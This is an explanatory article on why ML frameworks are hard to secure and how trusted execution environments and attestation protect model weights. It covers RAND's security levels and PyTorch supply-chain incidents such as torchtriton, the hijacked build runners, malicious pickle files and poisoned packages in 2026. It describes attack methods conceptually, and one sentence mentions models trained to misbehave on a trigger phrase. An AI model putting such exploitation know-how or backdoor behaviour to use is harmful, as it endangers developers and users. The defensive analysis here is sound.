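# Why machine-learning frameworks are hard to secure, and trusted execution environments for AI chips

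## What must be trusted when a model is trained or served

A machine-learning framework is a software library for defining and training neural networks. PyTorch is the best-known example. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the network performs well, and the developer saves them in one or more files. A different program, an inference engine such as vLLM, later loads the weights and uses them to answer users' requests. Both programs run the heavy arithmetic on accelerators, chips made for neural networks, most of which are graphics processors (GPUs).

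A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the policy research institute RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the structure of the weights.

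Some secrets about as valuable as model weights can stay offline. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) cites cryptocurrency "cold wallets" and the root keys behind website certificates, both of which their owners can disconnect from the internet entirely. Weights are almost useless offline. To earn money from them, a company must load them, decrypted, onto machines that take requests from the public, and to improve them, it must load them onto machines that its researchers can reach.

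The hardware industry's main answer to this exposure is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer whose memory the processor prevents the rest of the machine from reading. A remote party can check what the TEE contains before sending it anything secret. Server CPUs had TEEs long before accelerators did. A TEE that runs a model must also contain the software that runs the model, and that software is large and has faults.

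### From the disk to the chip

When a company serves its model from a server rented from a cloud provider, the weights start out on a storage system. They are normally encrypted, with the key in a separate key management service, so whoever runs the storage has only ciphertext. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes the software around the weights in OpenAI's research clusters in 2024: Microsoft's Azure cloud, an Azure service that checks identities, a key management service for credentials, and Kubernetes, which places and starts programs across many machines.

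No one can run a large model on ciphertext at a practical speed, so when the inference engine starts, it obtains the key and decrypts the weights into the ordinary memory of the host (the machine, its operating system and its administrators). The engine relies on the framework for deserialization, which turns stored bytes back into program objects. The application around the engine includes the web server, the logging and the billing code. All of these need outside software to run, and that software has dependencies of its own. Code in the same process shares memory, so a small library that formats log entries can read the same addresses as the code that multiplies matrices.

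The company usually packs all this into a container, an image that holds a program and everything it depends on. A container runtime unpacks the image and starts it. Nova DasSarma, then lead systems architect at the AI company Anthropic, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2022 that engineers can build containers that improve security, but most containers do not. Containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, which manages the memory of every process. The runtime usually has the administrator rights it needs to enter any container it has started.

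Next, the driver, the software that operates the accelerator, copies the weights to the accelerator's own memory. It sets up both ends of the transfer and can read the data being transferred. The hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and divides one physical server into several virtual machines for different customers. It assigns physical memory to each virtual machine and can read all the memory of an ordinary one. The cloud provider's administrators control the hypervisor. Firmware is the lowest layer, the code built into the machine's chips that runs before any operating system does. The CPU, the accelerator and the small controller that technicians use to manage the server remotely each have their own firmware.

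| Layer | How it reaches the weights | With a protected virtual machine and accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Application and dependencies | Often share a process or container with the engine | Still trusted |
| Inference engine | Loads the weights and keeps them in use | Still trusted |
| Framework | Deserializes them and computes with them | Still trusted |
| Container runtime and guest kernel | Control every process in the virtual machine | Still trusted |
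| Driver | Copies them to the accelerator | Still trusted |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Control the physical memory | Can stop the work, cannot read it |
| Firmware | Runs beneath everything else | Still trusted in the CPU and accelerator, largely excluded elsewhere |

The right-hand column previews the discussion of TEEs below. Protected hardware removes the need to trust the cloud provider's software, but most of what the model's owner supplies must still be trusted.

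Training exposes the weights more because they change at every step, the training program regularly saves copies (checkpoints) to storage, and a large run spreads the model over many machines, each with the full stack. OpenAI counts the research infrastructure and the credentials that give access to it as attack surface. For old checkpoints that nobody is using, DasSarma advised encrypting them, moving them to an archive that takes hours to restore from, and setting an alarm for any attempt to restore them.

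### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that nobody outside the company obtains the weights, then on an ordinary rented server every row of the table belongs to the trusted computing base, since a flaw in any one layer may be enough to expose them. A part is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it.

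The usual advice is to keep this base small, but AI systems make that hard. Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and the governance researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) that the Linux kernel alone has over 20 million lines of code, and that it is one component among many. That figure somewhat overstates how much code a server must trust, because much of the kernel consists of drivers for devices that a given server does not have. But even a twentieth of the kernel is a million lines. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read that much, and the kernel's developers would have changed the code many times by then.

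Reading code is also a weak test of its security, because a reviewer has to notice every flaw to stop an attacker who needs only one. Many flaws lie in how two components interact, where neither looks wrong by itself. Even known flaws can be hard to fix. DasSarma recalled trying to move systems at a US government biotechnology centre to a newer version of their operating system. The upgrade broke the component that looked up users, and she had not solved the problem when she left, after several months of work on it. Such difficulties explain why known flaws go unfixed, and why exploiting flaws that already have a patch is first on RAND's list of ways to steal weights.

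Formal verification can provide stronger assurance than review. An engineer states in logic how a program must behave, then constructs a proof that it behaves that way for every possible input. If the proof and its assumptions hold, the program is free of whole classes of flaws. Large programs are hard to verify because, as DasSarma explained to 80,000 Hours, the possible inputs multiply as a program grows, so engineers have to split it into parts, prove each one, and then reason about how the parts fit together. She cited proven microkernels, which are operating-system cores with very limited functions, most of them from academic laboratories, but said that few large pieces of software are built this way. She thought wide adoption would require significant advances in programming-language theory.

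One compromise is to leave the large system unverified and let it communicate with the outside only through a small gatekeeper program that engineers have verified and that sanitizes all input. This gives attackers fewer ways in, but it does not fix flaws in the large system, and a harmful request that looks well formed will still get through.

A reader's comment under Ladish and Heim's post criticizes machine-learning software in particular. The commenter, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, described a jumble of packages from "minimally policed public repositories" and big bundles from many vendors, who had mostly not put security first. These bundles included drivers, Nvidia's CUDA software for programming GPUs, libraries, and model frameworks. The commenter added that solid infrastructure does not help when a Python notebook, a tool for running code interactively,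 listens for commands from the public internet by default. This is one anonymous engineer's experience, not a survey, but it does identify the layers that stay inside the trusted computing base after the cloud provider has been removed from it.

### How a trusted execution environment works

To isolate a TEE, the processor tracks which areas of memory belong to it and blocks all other software from reading them, including the hypervisor and the host's operating system. Memory encryption protects the data if someone bypasses the processor and reads the memory modules directly. An engine on the chip encrypts data on its way out to the modules and decrypts it on the way back, so a copy of the memory is ciphertext.

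RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* says that confidential computing protects data and code "even if the underlying operating system or software stack is compromised". This holds when the compromised software is beneath or beside the TEE. Encryption doesn't protect against an intruder who has taken over a program inside the TEE, because the processor decrypts memory for whatever code runs there.

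Early TEEs were small, and developers had to write programs specially for them. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, features of current server CPUs, instead protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Operators can move existing software into one with few changes, which explains much of the interest in the technique. But that software can include a full operating system, a framework and hundreds of dependencies.

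Isolation is worth little to a model's owner who cannot tell whether it is switched on. The cloud provider could run an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. Attestation settles the point, and it connects to the release of the key as follows:

1. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and settings that it loads.
2. Software inside the TEE generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves.
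3. The model owner's key server sends a random number, which stops anybody from replaying an old answer.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and the TEE's public key. The key it signs with traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with a list of versions that the owner has approved.
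6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it. Only that TEE can open it.

The weights can now arrive encrypted and be decrypted inside the trusted execution environment. This last stage, key release, lets a bad measurement block decryption. Without it, the bad measurement would only be recorded in a log.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns different responsibilities to the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software. The operator manages the physical host, firmware rollout, networking, storage and monitoring. NVIDIA trusts it to keep the service available and launch virtual machines correctly, but not to have unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of decrypted memory. If the hardware works as its maker claims, the operator can't obtain these even with physical access to every machine.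 The software supplier provides and patches the tools for measurement and attestation, and ensures that key release follows the rules. It gets no production keys unless it also runs the key-release service.

The trusted computing base includes the manufacturer's design and signing keys, the key server, and whoever draws up the list of approved measurements. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post on commercial services of this type, similarly points out that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

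### What a measurement proves

A machine starts in stages, each of which loads the next, so the hardware needs one value that covers the whole sequence. It builds that value as a chain:

new value = H(old value || hash of next component)

H is a cryptographic hash function. It turns an input of any length into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same result. The two bars mean that the hardware joins the pieces end to end before hashing them.

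As a toy example, let H multiply the old value by 7, add the hash of the next component, and keep the remainder after division by 97. (Anyone could reverse this function, so it would be useless in practice.) Suppose the chain starts at 0 and the hashes are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the kernel, and 80 for the image with the inference engine and framework.

- After the firmware: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12.
- After the kernel: 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, remainder 32.
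- After the inference image: 7 × 32 + 80 = 304, remainder 13.

The hardware signs 13. The key server has already calculated the same value from the software versions its owner approved, so it releases the key. If an intruder swaps in an altered kernel with the hash 46, the second value becomes 33 and the third 20, and the server refuses. The loading order also matters, since the chain would end at 41 if the kernel loaded before the firmware. Because each value depends on the one before it, software that loads late cannot erase the trace of something bad that loaded early. To get back to the expected result, it would have to find an input that produces that exact value, which a real hash function makes infeasible.

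Suppose, though, that the approved inference image contains a flaw that makes the engine run an attacker's commands when it receives a malformed request. The image's hash is still 80, as it was when the owner approved it. The chain ends at 13, the signature is genuine, and the server releases the key. An hour later, the attacker sends the malformed request and reads the weights from inside the TEE. The measurement is still 13 because it records only what the machine loaded. Every step of the protocol worked, and the measurement correctly identified code that was unsafe.

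The same gap opens whenever a program fetches more software after it starts. If the inference image downloads a Python package on its first run, and nothing adds that package to the chain, the owner has approved the program that downloads it but has no record of the package itself. A careful operator includes every dependency in the image beforehand, so that the measurement covers the package. The owner still doesn't know whether anybody has read the package's code.

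Knowing exactly which code runs is still useful. When researchers publish a flaw, the owner can remove the affected version from the approved list, and machines that have not updated will not receive a key the next time they start. Outsiders can also inspect a published image and confirm that the server runs only that image.

### Accelerators come late to the scheme

A CPU's TEE does not protect data on other chips. If the accelerator has no protection of its own, the weights sit unencrypted once they move from the CPU's protected memory to the accelerator, which does nearly all the computation. In 2022, DasSarma's example of good hardware protection was Apple's M1 laptop chip, which kept passwords in hardware designed to resist extraction. She was less hopeful about the AI industry, and said that if a group built human-level AI "in our kitchen" at that time, it would be stolen.

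OpenAI observed in a May 2024 post that trusted computing had long been available on CPUs but had "eluded GPUs and AI accelerators until recently". According to elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, extending confidential computing to GPUs first became possible in 2023.

OpenAI asked for three properties. A GPU should be able to prove cryptographically that it is genuine and unaltered. Weights should stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, so that a break-in at the host or the storage system exposes only ciphertext. Each GPU should also have a unique identity, so that developers can encrypt weights for particular chips, or users can encrypt their requests all the way to the chips that serve them. OpenAI called the technology nascent, noted that confidential-computing technologies for CPUs had had "their share of vulnerabilities", and expected GPUs to have them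 too.

All three properties defend against an attacker who comes from outside the GPU's legitimate software. Network isolation, another of the post's six measures, matters more against an attacker who comes through that software. It cuts an AI system off from the internet and other untrusted networks, so an intruder inside the inference engine has access to the weights but no easy way to move terabytes of them out. OpenAI conceded that this suits only some uses, since a public service must respond to outside users. The other four measures are physical and operational security in data centres, audits specific to AI, the use of AI in defence, and continued research with overlapping controls, on the assumption that any single control may fail.

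Since then, Apple, Google and Meta have each deployed a service that runs models out of the hosting company's reach, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Nvidia sells GPUs with a protected mode, but support on other accelerators is still uneven.

### RAND's five security levels

How much of this a developer needs depends on who is likely to attack. RAND sorted attackers into five categories of increasing capability and defined a security level for each. SL1 is meant to withstand amateurs, SL2 professionals who take easy opportunities, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 those agencies' top-priority operations.

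The security levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials and staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights. The experts rated each attack from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation by each category of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company. A defence against an attack is first included at the lowest level whose attackers were rated above 1. For eight of the 38 attacks, the experts gave the three weakest categories a 1 and states a higher rating, so defences against those eight begin at SL4 or SL5.

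The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking by weaker attackers but agreed little about what states can do. On attacks specific to AI, which include flaws in the machine-learning stack and deliberate corruption of its supply chain, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. RAND treated that uncertainty as a reason for concern and for more research. The scores are therefore least informative for the layers that a TEE leaves inside the trusted computing base.

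Protected hardware becomes central at the top of the scale. SecurityWeek's 2024 coverage of the study highlighted RAND's call for hardware that decrypts weights for use but never releases them in decrypted form. It also reported RAND's warnings that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place and that defending an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". Irregular, a security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, likewise presents confidential computing as one part of a system for protecting weights, especially those of models with dangerous capabilities.

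*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the highest level of RAND's scale, which RAND had described in general terms, into requirements for AI data centres. It aims to let developers keep working productively and updating their systems. A later RAND report applies the same method to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, and defines five levels for protecting them. A TEE cannot contain these insights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

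To protect the weights from a state, hardware of the kind RAND called for needs physical protection, because a state may get hold of the machine, and RAND's list includes "penetration of physical hardware security". The key to the weights also has to be generated inside the TEE and stay there. The key-release procedure described earlier leaves a copy on a key server, where an attacker could steal it. Generating the key inside the TEE avoids that copy, but the encrypted weights are then lost if the hardware fails, unless another attested TEE also holds the key.

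The remaining condition is that the TEE should run only code that someone has audited and signed. The hardware can check the signature quickly, and the signature shows who approved the program. Auditing is harder because people have to read and understand the program and everything it depends on, and an inference stack that includes PyTorch has a lot of code to read.

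## PyTorch: dependencies, build system and model files

vLLM and many other inference engines run on top of PyTorch, so an audit of the engine has to include the framework. An undated code analysis, *pytorch / pytorch*, counts 1,190,840 lines of main code in 6,667 files, and another 476,501 lines of tests. At 200 lines an hour, the reading speed assumed earlier for the Linux kernel, one person would need almost 6,000 hours for the main code, or about three working years.

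Contributors would keep changing the code in the meantime. *GitHub / pytorch / pytorch*, Ecosyste.ms' statistics on the project's repository, lists 79,813 changes by 5,024 people in the not quite nine years to July 2025. At that rate, about 24 a day, over 26,000 more would arrive before the reader finished. In a slightly later snapshot, Ecosyste.ms counted 17,043 open issues, which can be bug reports, feature requests or questions.

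### What an installation contains

About two-thirds of PyTorch's main code is in C++ or C/C++ header files. Python makes up 18%, and CUDA code for Nvidia's GPUs about 7%. Researchers mostly write Python, which is convenient but slow, and the C++ and CUDA code underneath does the arithmetic. C++ does not check that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. If the code miscalculates the size of an array, a crafted input can overwrite neighbouring data and sometimes take control of the process. Python checks this automatically, so such mistakes tend to be in the C++ and CUDA code, which fewer users read.

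PyTorch is large partly because it contains many versions of the same operation. Multiplying two matrices requires different code on an Intel CPU, an Nvidia GPU, an AMD GPU and an Apple laptop, and each version has to handle several number formats. For training, most operations also need a second routine that calculates how the result would change if the inputs changed slightly. getStack's *pytorch / pytorch*, an automatic survey of the repository, found nine languages in late 2025, including Java, JavaScript, Objective-C and GLSL, a language for graphics chips. OpenNN's *Source lines of code*, a comparison by the maker of a much smaller C++ library, says a low line count is an advantage for some products, but acknowledges that PyTorch's breadth is valuable for what people do with it.

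PyTorch also depends on software that other people wrote. Its build instructions call for CUDA and for MKL, Intel's mathematics library. A PyTorch fork's copy of the instructions adds tools for the Rust language, a linear-algebra library for GPUs, and "submodules", which are other projects' source code that the build downloads along with PyTorch's own. Most users don't build PyTorch themselves. They run pip, Python's installer, which downloads a package that PyTorch's build system has already compiled. On a Linux machine with an Nvidia GPU, pip also downloads about two dozen other packages. Most are Nvidia libraries, but they also include Triton, a compiler for GPU code, and Jinja2, a text-template tool made popular by web developers, which PyTorch uses to generate GPU code. Jinja2 depends on MarkupSafe, which makes text safe to display on a web page. MarkupSafe is therefore a transitive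 dependency of PyTorch, and when it runs, it runs in the process that holds the model weights.

Research habits also make PyTorch harder to secure. A researcher who reads about a faster way to compute attention, the central operation in a language model, wants to try it that week and may write custom GPU code or use someone else's. PyTorch publishes nightly builds of its latest code for people who cannot wait for the next stable release. It also keeps old functions because published experiments depend on them. PyTorch can generate and compile GPU code while a program is running, so a machine that only serves a model may contain a compiler. A TEE's measurement covers that compiler but not the code it will produce.

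An attacker can get into this software without finding a bug in a million lines of code. In the cases below, people got in through the installer, the machines that build the releases, and the files that hold the models.

### The torchtriton package

In late 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds needed Triton. PyTorch offered its own copy, named torchtriton, on its own package index, a server from which pip can download packages. Nobody had registered that name on the public Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python packages come from and anyone can register an unused name.

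In the last week of December, somebody uploaded a package to PyPI under the same name as one that PyTorch's nightly builds required. PyTorch's notice explained that PyPI takes precedence when pip finds a name in two places, so pip installed the attacker's package instead of the official one. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. The attacker needed no password or access to PyTorch's systems.

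PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December and warned everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip since 25 December. The stable releases were not affected. The false package contained a malicious program that ran when a user's code imported Triton. PyTorch didn't import Triton by default, so some people who installed the package never ran the program.

On machines where it did run, the program collected the user name, the machine's name and the environment variables, which often include passwords and access tokens. It also read the folder of SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines, and the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory. It sent the data out disguised as lookups of internet addresses, which many firewalls allow because almost every program needs them.

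The program skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could not have stolen a model with 7 billion two-byte weights, which takes up 14 gigabytes, or 140,000 times that limit. The login keys and tokens were more valuable anyway, since they might give an attacker access to the server where a company keeps all its models.

*In-depth Analysis of the PyTorch Dependency Confusion Administered Malware* (Morag) reports that thousands of people downloaded the program, and that the uploader claimed to be a security researcher whose work had gone wrong. According to the cloud-security company Wiz (2022), the uploader also claimed to have deleted all the data. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and PyTorch's users had to replace their keys whether or not it was true.

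PyTorch renamed its dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so nobody else could take the name. It also withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton and asked PyPI to delete the fake package and hand over the torchtriton name. These steps protect only those two names, because pip still treats the public index as a valid source for any package name. Every organization with a private index therefore has to reserve its own names or configure pip to use only the private index.

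A TEE would have partly limited this attack. If a company had approved an inference image from November 2022 that contained every dependency, its servers would have kept running the November software. But a company that built a new image from nightly packages on 28 December would have approved the malicious program too. Attestation limits the danger to the times when someone builds an image, when the company still depends on pip and the package indexes.

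### The machines that build the releases

Even when a dependency's source code is clean, users can download a malicious version if an attacker compromises the build system, which compiles the code, tests it and uploads the result. In August 2023, the security engineers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan took control of parts of PyTorch's build system.

PyTorch keeps its code on GitHub and uses a GitHub service to run its tests. When an outsider proposes a change, the service starts a series of jobs on a machine called a runner. GitHub supplies most runners and, according to DevClass, deletes each one after a single job. A project can also attach its own machines, where files and running programs may remain from one job to the next. PyTorch had several such machines, and some have names that refer to AMD's GPU software, which suggests that PyTorch attached them partly to test its code on the different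 chips it supports.

GitHub advises against attaching such machines to a public repository because a proposed change can include code that they will execute. PyTorch used GitHub's default safeguard, which required a maintainer to approve jobs from first-time contributors but not from anyone whose work PyTorch had accepted before. Stawinski and Khan submitted a correction to a typo in a documentation file. After PyTorch accepted it, their jobs no longer needed approval.

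They then proposed a second change, marked as a draft so that nobody would be notified. It started jobs that ran their code on three of PyTorch's own machines. The code installed a second copy of GitHub's official runner program, connected to an account they controlled. To a security monitor, this copy looked like the one already there, and it contacted the same servers. They had full administrator rights on at least one of the machines.

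Stawinski and Khan then waited for PyTorch to run a legitimate job on the same machine. GitHub would give that job a temporary token for working with the repository, and some of these tokens gave write access as well as read access. They copied one that did and used it to add Stawinski's name to the title of PyTorch 2.0.1, the newest release at the time. They could have used the same token to attach a malicious file to the release.

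Stawinski and Khan used further tokens to obtain the long-lived credentials of two of PyTorch's automated accounts, which had access to more than 93 repositories. PyTorch required a second account to approve each change to its main code. One of the automated accounts could propose a change and the other could approve it, so together they could probably have met this requirement without any human reading the code. Stawinski and Khan did not try this, but earlier changes in the repository indicated that it would work. They also obtained keys to the cloud storage that held PyTorch's releases and confirmed that the keys gave them write access.

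Stawinski and Khan reported the problem to Meta, where PyTorch began, on 9 August 2023. Earlier that year another researcher, Marcus Young, had run his own code on one of PyTorch's runners and received $10,000 for reporting it. Meta declared the new problem mitigated in October, but Stawinski and Khan disagreed. In December Meta paid them $5,000 plus 10% for the delay. Their account appeared on 11 January 2024, according to Wiz's catalogue of cloud incidents (2024). PyTorch had added controls around its runners but had decided against the remedy the two recommended, which was to require approval for every outsider's jobs. They had not studied the new controls closely enough to judge them.

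A developer on the forum Hacker News, quoted by DevClass, agreed that jobs from outsiders should have no access to secrets, but thought this impractical because even downloading a standard operating-system image can require a token. The developer added that most teams won't spend the time needed to secure their builds.

An intruder who replaces a finished PyTorch release leaves the source code unchanged, so an audit of the source would not reveal the attack. A signature may not reveal it either, because if the intruder controls the build system and that system signs whatever it produces, the malicious release gets a valid signature. Stronger evidence that a release matches its source comes from a second party who compiles the same source on separate machines and gets an identical file. This is difficult for large projects because the output can depend on the versions of many compilers and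 libraries.

Criminals exploited the same kind of weakness the following year in Ultralytics, a PyTorch-based library for recognizing objects in images. According to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, they used a previously reported flaw in the library's GitHub build jobs to publish a malicious version on 4 December 2024. The library had almost 60 million downloads by then. The attackers used the malicious version to mine cryptocurrency, but they could have stolen credentials or models from everyone who installed it.

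### Model files that run code

The remaining route requires only that a user open a file, with no access to PyTorch's packages. A trained model in PyTorch is a Python object, usually a dictionary that pairs the name of each layer with an array of numbers. PyTorch saves models using pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter included with Python carries out in order. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as those that store a number or gather items into a list. But pickle has to handle any type of object, including types that programmers define themselves, so it has one instruction that finds a function by name in any installed module and another that calls the function with values from the file. An ordinary model file uses these two to rebuild its arrays. A malicious file can use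 them to find and call a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, before the user does anything with the model, and the loaded model can still work normally.

This matters because people exchange models all the time. A developer may download a dozen versions of an open model in an afternoon to compare them, and few developers would think of a file of numbers as a program.

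In response, PyTorch added a loading option named "weights_only", which uses a restricted interpreter that refuses any function outside a short approved list. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* says the option is meant to limit a file to simple types of data such as dictionaries, lists and tensors (PyTorch's arrays). For years users had to switch it on themselves, until version 2.6, released in January 2025, made it the default. The change stopped some older files from loading, because researchers had often saved whole model objects with their own code attached. Users can still load such a file by switching the option off, but the file can then run any code.

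PyTorch's security documentation had described loading with this option as safe, but the researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a suitably made file could still run commands. In the report, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Zhou points out that people used the option precisely because they knew the older way of loading was dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and also made the option the default.

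Docker Scout also lists a statistical forecast, which put the chance of anyone exploiting this flaw within 30 days at about 0.2%. That is compatible with the severity score, because the score measures how much damage an attack could do and the forecast estimates how likely attacks are. The low forecast should not do much to reassure a laboratory with valuable weights, because an attack in which an intelligence service sends one file to one researcher would probably never appear in the underlying data.

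Zhou later found another flaw in the restricted interpreter. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the interpreter failed to check some instructions and sizes in the file. One instruction adds entries to a dictionary, but the interpreter also ran it on objects that were not dictionaries. A file could also declare an array to be larger than the data it supplied. If a file declares 1,000 numbers and contains 6, a program that relies on the declared size will treat the memory after the sixth number as part of the array. Either mistake can corrupt memory, and a skilled attacker may be able to use that to take control of the process. The approved list of functions does not prevent this, because the attack does not call a forbidden function.

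Version 2.10.0 fixed the second flaw, which became public on 27 January 2026. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation, according to GCVE (2026), another database. Fixes take a while to spread, and in June Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Debian operating system as vulnerable. The older package was version 1.13.1, which also predates the fix for the first flaw.

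Safetensors, a format that the PyTorch Foundation now hosts, doesn't need an interpreter. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader doesn't have to restrict which functions a file can call. A file starts with the length of its header. The header lists each array's name, number format and dimensions, and gives the positions where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file is the arrays' numbers. For an array with 2 rows and 3 columns of four-byte numbers, the header might give positions 0 to 24, and the loader can confirm that 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 before it reads the array.

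The safetensors loader can still have bugs in how it reads the header, but it is small enough for engineers to test thoroughly. A model also needs code that defines how its layers fit together, and some publishers supply their own Python code with the safetensors file. A user who agrees to run that code takes the same risk as one who loads a pickle file. The model's weights can also be harmful if somebody has trained it to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Safetensors does not detect this, because it is designed only to stop the file from harming the computer that loads it.

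A pickle file can run code, and it is loaded after the TEE has been measured. An operator can add the hash of each model file to the chain of measurements, which prevents a swap but does not make the file safe. Some serving software has also used pickle for messages between machines, which lets anyone who can send it a message run code on the receiving machine.

### How common flaws are in machine-learning libraries

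Two bugs in one loader are too few to judge the field by. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) draws on 854 machine-learning repositories from GitHub and a database of Python security advisories. It also covers 93 distinct threats: 26 from MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems), 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. A system based on a language model extracted the details from over 300 articles.

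Among the repositories, flaws were most prominent in TensorFlow (Google's machine-learning framework), OpenCV (an image library), Notebook (an interactive programming tool) and NumPy (an array library). The most frequent kinds were denial of service, failure to check input, and buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. Many of these flaws would not expose weights, because a denial-of-service flaw lets an attacker crash a program but not read from it. Input-checking failures and buffer overflows can expose weights, and one would expect both in libraries that contain a lot of C++ and accept complicated files.

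The dependencies behind the most severe flaws included the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL, the image libraries ImageMagick and Pillow, and the text editor Vim. None of these was made for machine learning, and all but the kernel can end up in a container just because they were in the developer's base image. Foundjem and colleagues also found clusters of flaws around particular libraries and model hubs, where projects tracked problems poorly and fixes did not reach dependent software. Debian's old PyTorch packages fit that description.

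The ranking of libraries deserves less weight. Projects get more flaw reports when more people examine them, and TensorFlow has had a great deal of attention. Some of the automatic sorting was also wrong. The study gives GPT-2, a transformer language model, as an example of a convolutional network, a design used mainly for images. PyTorch is not among the four most prominent repositories, which could mean that it has fewer flaws or that fewer people have reported them.

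### Poisoned packages in 2026, and the arithmetic of dependencies

Those counts mostly cover mistakes. In 2026, attackers also planted malicious code in several packages that AI developers use. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook lists three prominent cases on PyPI within six weeks: LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models, on 24 March; Xinference, an inference server, on 22 April; and PyTorch Lightning on 30 April.

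PyTorch Lightning is a library that handles much of the routine code in training a PyTorch model. Two of its releases, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, were malicious. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that when a program imported the compromised library, hidden code started a background process, downloaded a tool for running JavaScript and used it to run a long, disguised script. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* adds that the script stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages.

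Sonatype, which sells tools for checking dependencies, attributes the releases to a takeover of the publisher's account. But on 12 May the advisory from Lightning AI, the company behind the library, still described the cause as under investigation. In the advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, the company told users to go back to version 2.6.1, rebuild their systems and replace every credential that the malware might have accessed. A group calling itself TeamPCP claimed the attack, but Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* noted that nobody had independently verified the claim.

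The attack spread beyond machine learning the same day, when somebody published a malicious version of intercom-client, a JavaScript package from Intercom, which makes customer-service software. GitLab's *GHSA-54pg-9963-v8vg* (2026) says that the publisher used credentials from a developer's compromised account and bypassed Intercom's build system. VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*, citing the security company Socket, reports that Intercom traced the theft to a machine on which someone had installed pyannote-audio, a library for analysing speech. Because pyannote-audio depends on PyTorch Lightning, pip also installed the malicious version of PyTorch Lightning, perhaps without that person knowing.

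LiteLLM was attacked a second time in October. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents appeared on PyPI in November. The attacker uploaded the second after PyPI had blocked the first. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit, whereas the torchtriton program ran only if the user's code imported Triton. The new malware also searched the environment variables of up to 300 other processes.

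Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, gave Help Net Security four ways to limit the damage: installing only approved versions from an internal copy of the package index, deleting each build machine after its job, letting credentials expire within an hour, and blocking connections to addresses that are not on an approved list. These measures would leave a malicious package with little to steal and nowhere to send it, but they suit a build machine better than an inference server, which has to hold the weights in memory while it runs.

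A simple sum shows why the number of dependencies matters so much. Suppose a project has 150 of them, and each has a 0.1% chance that an attacker will compromise it in a given year. These figures are only for illustration. The chance that one particular package stays clean is 0.999. If the packages are independent, the chance that all of them stay clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself 150 times, so the chance of at least one compromise is

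1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 1 − 0.861 = 0.139, or about 14%.

With 300 dependencies, the probability would be 26%. If the yearly chance per package were 1%, a project with 150 dependencies would have a 78% chance that at least one was compromised. These figures are the chance that a poisoned version exists, and a project is harmed only if it installs that version before it is removed. Many projects would install it in time to be harmed. After the first attack on LiteLLM, PyPI (2026) estimated that 40% to 50% of the package's installations took whatever version was newest.

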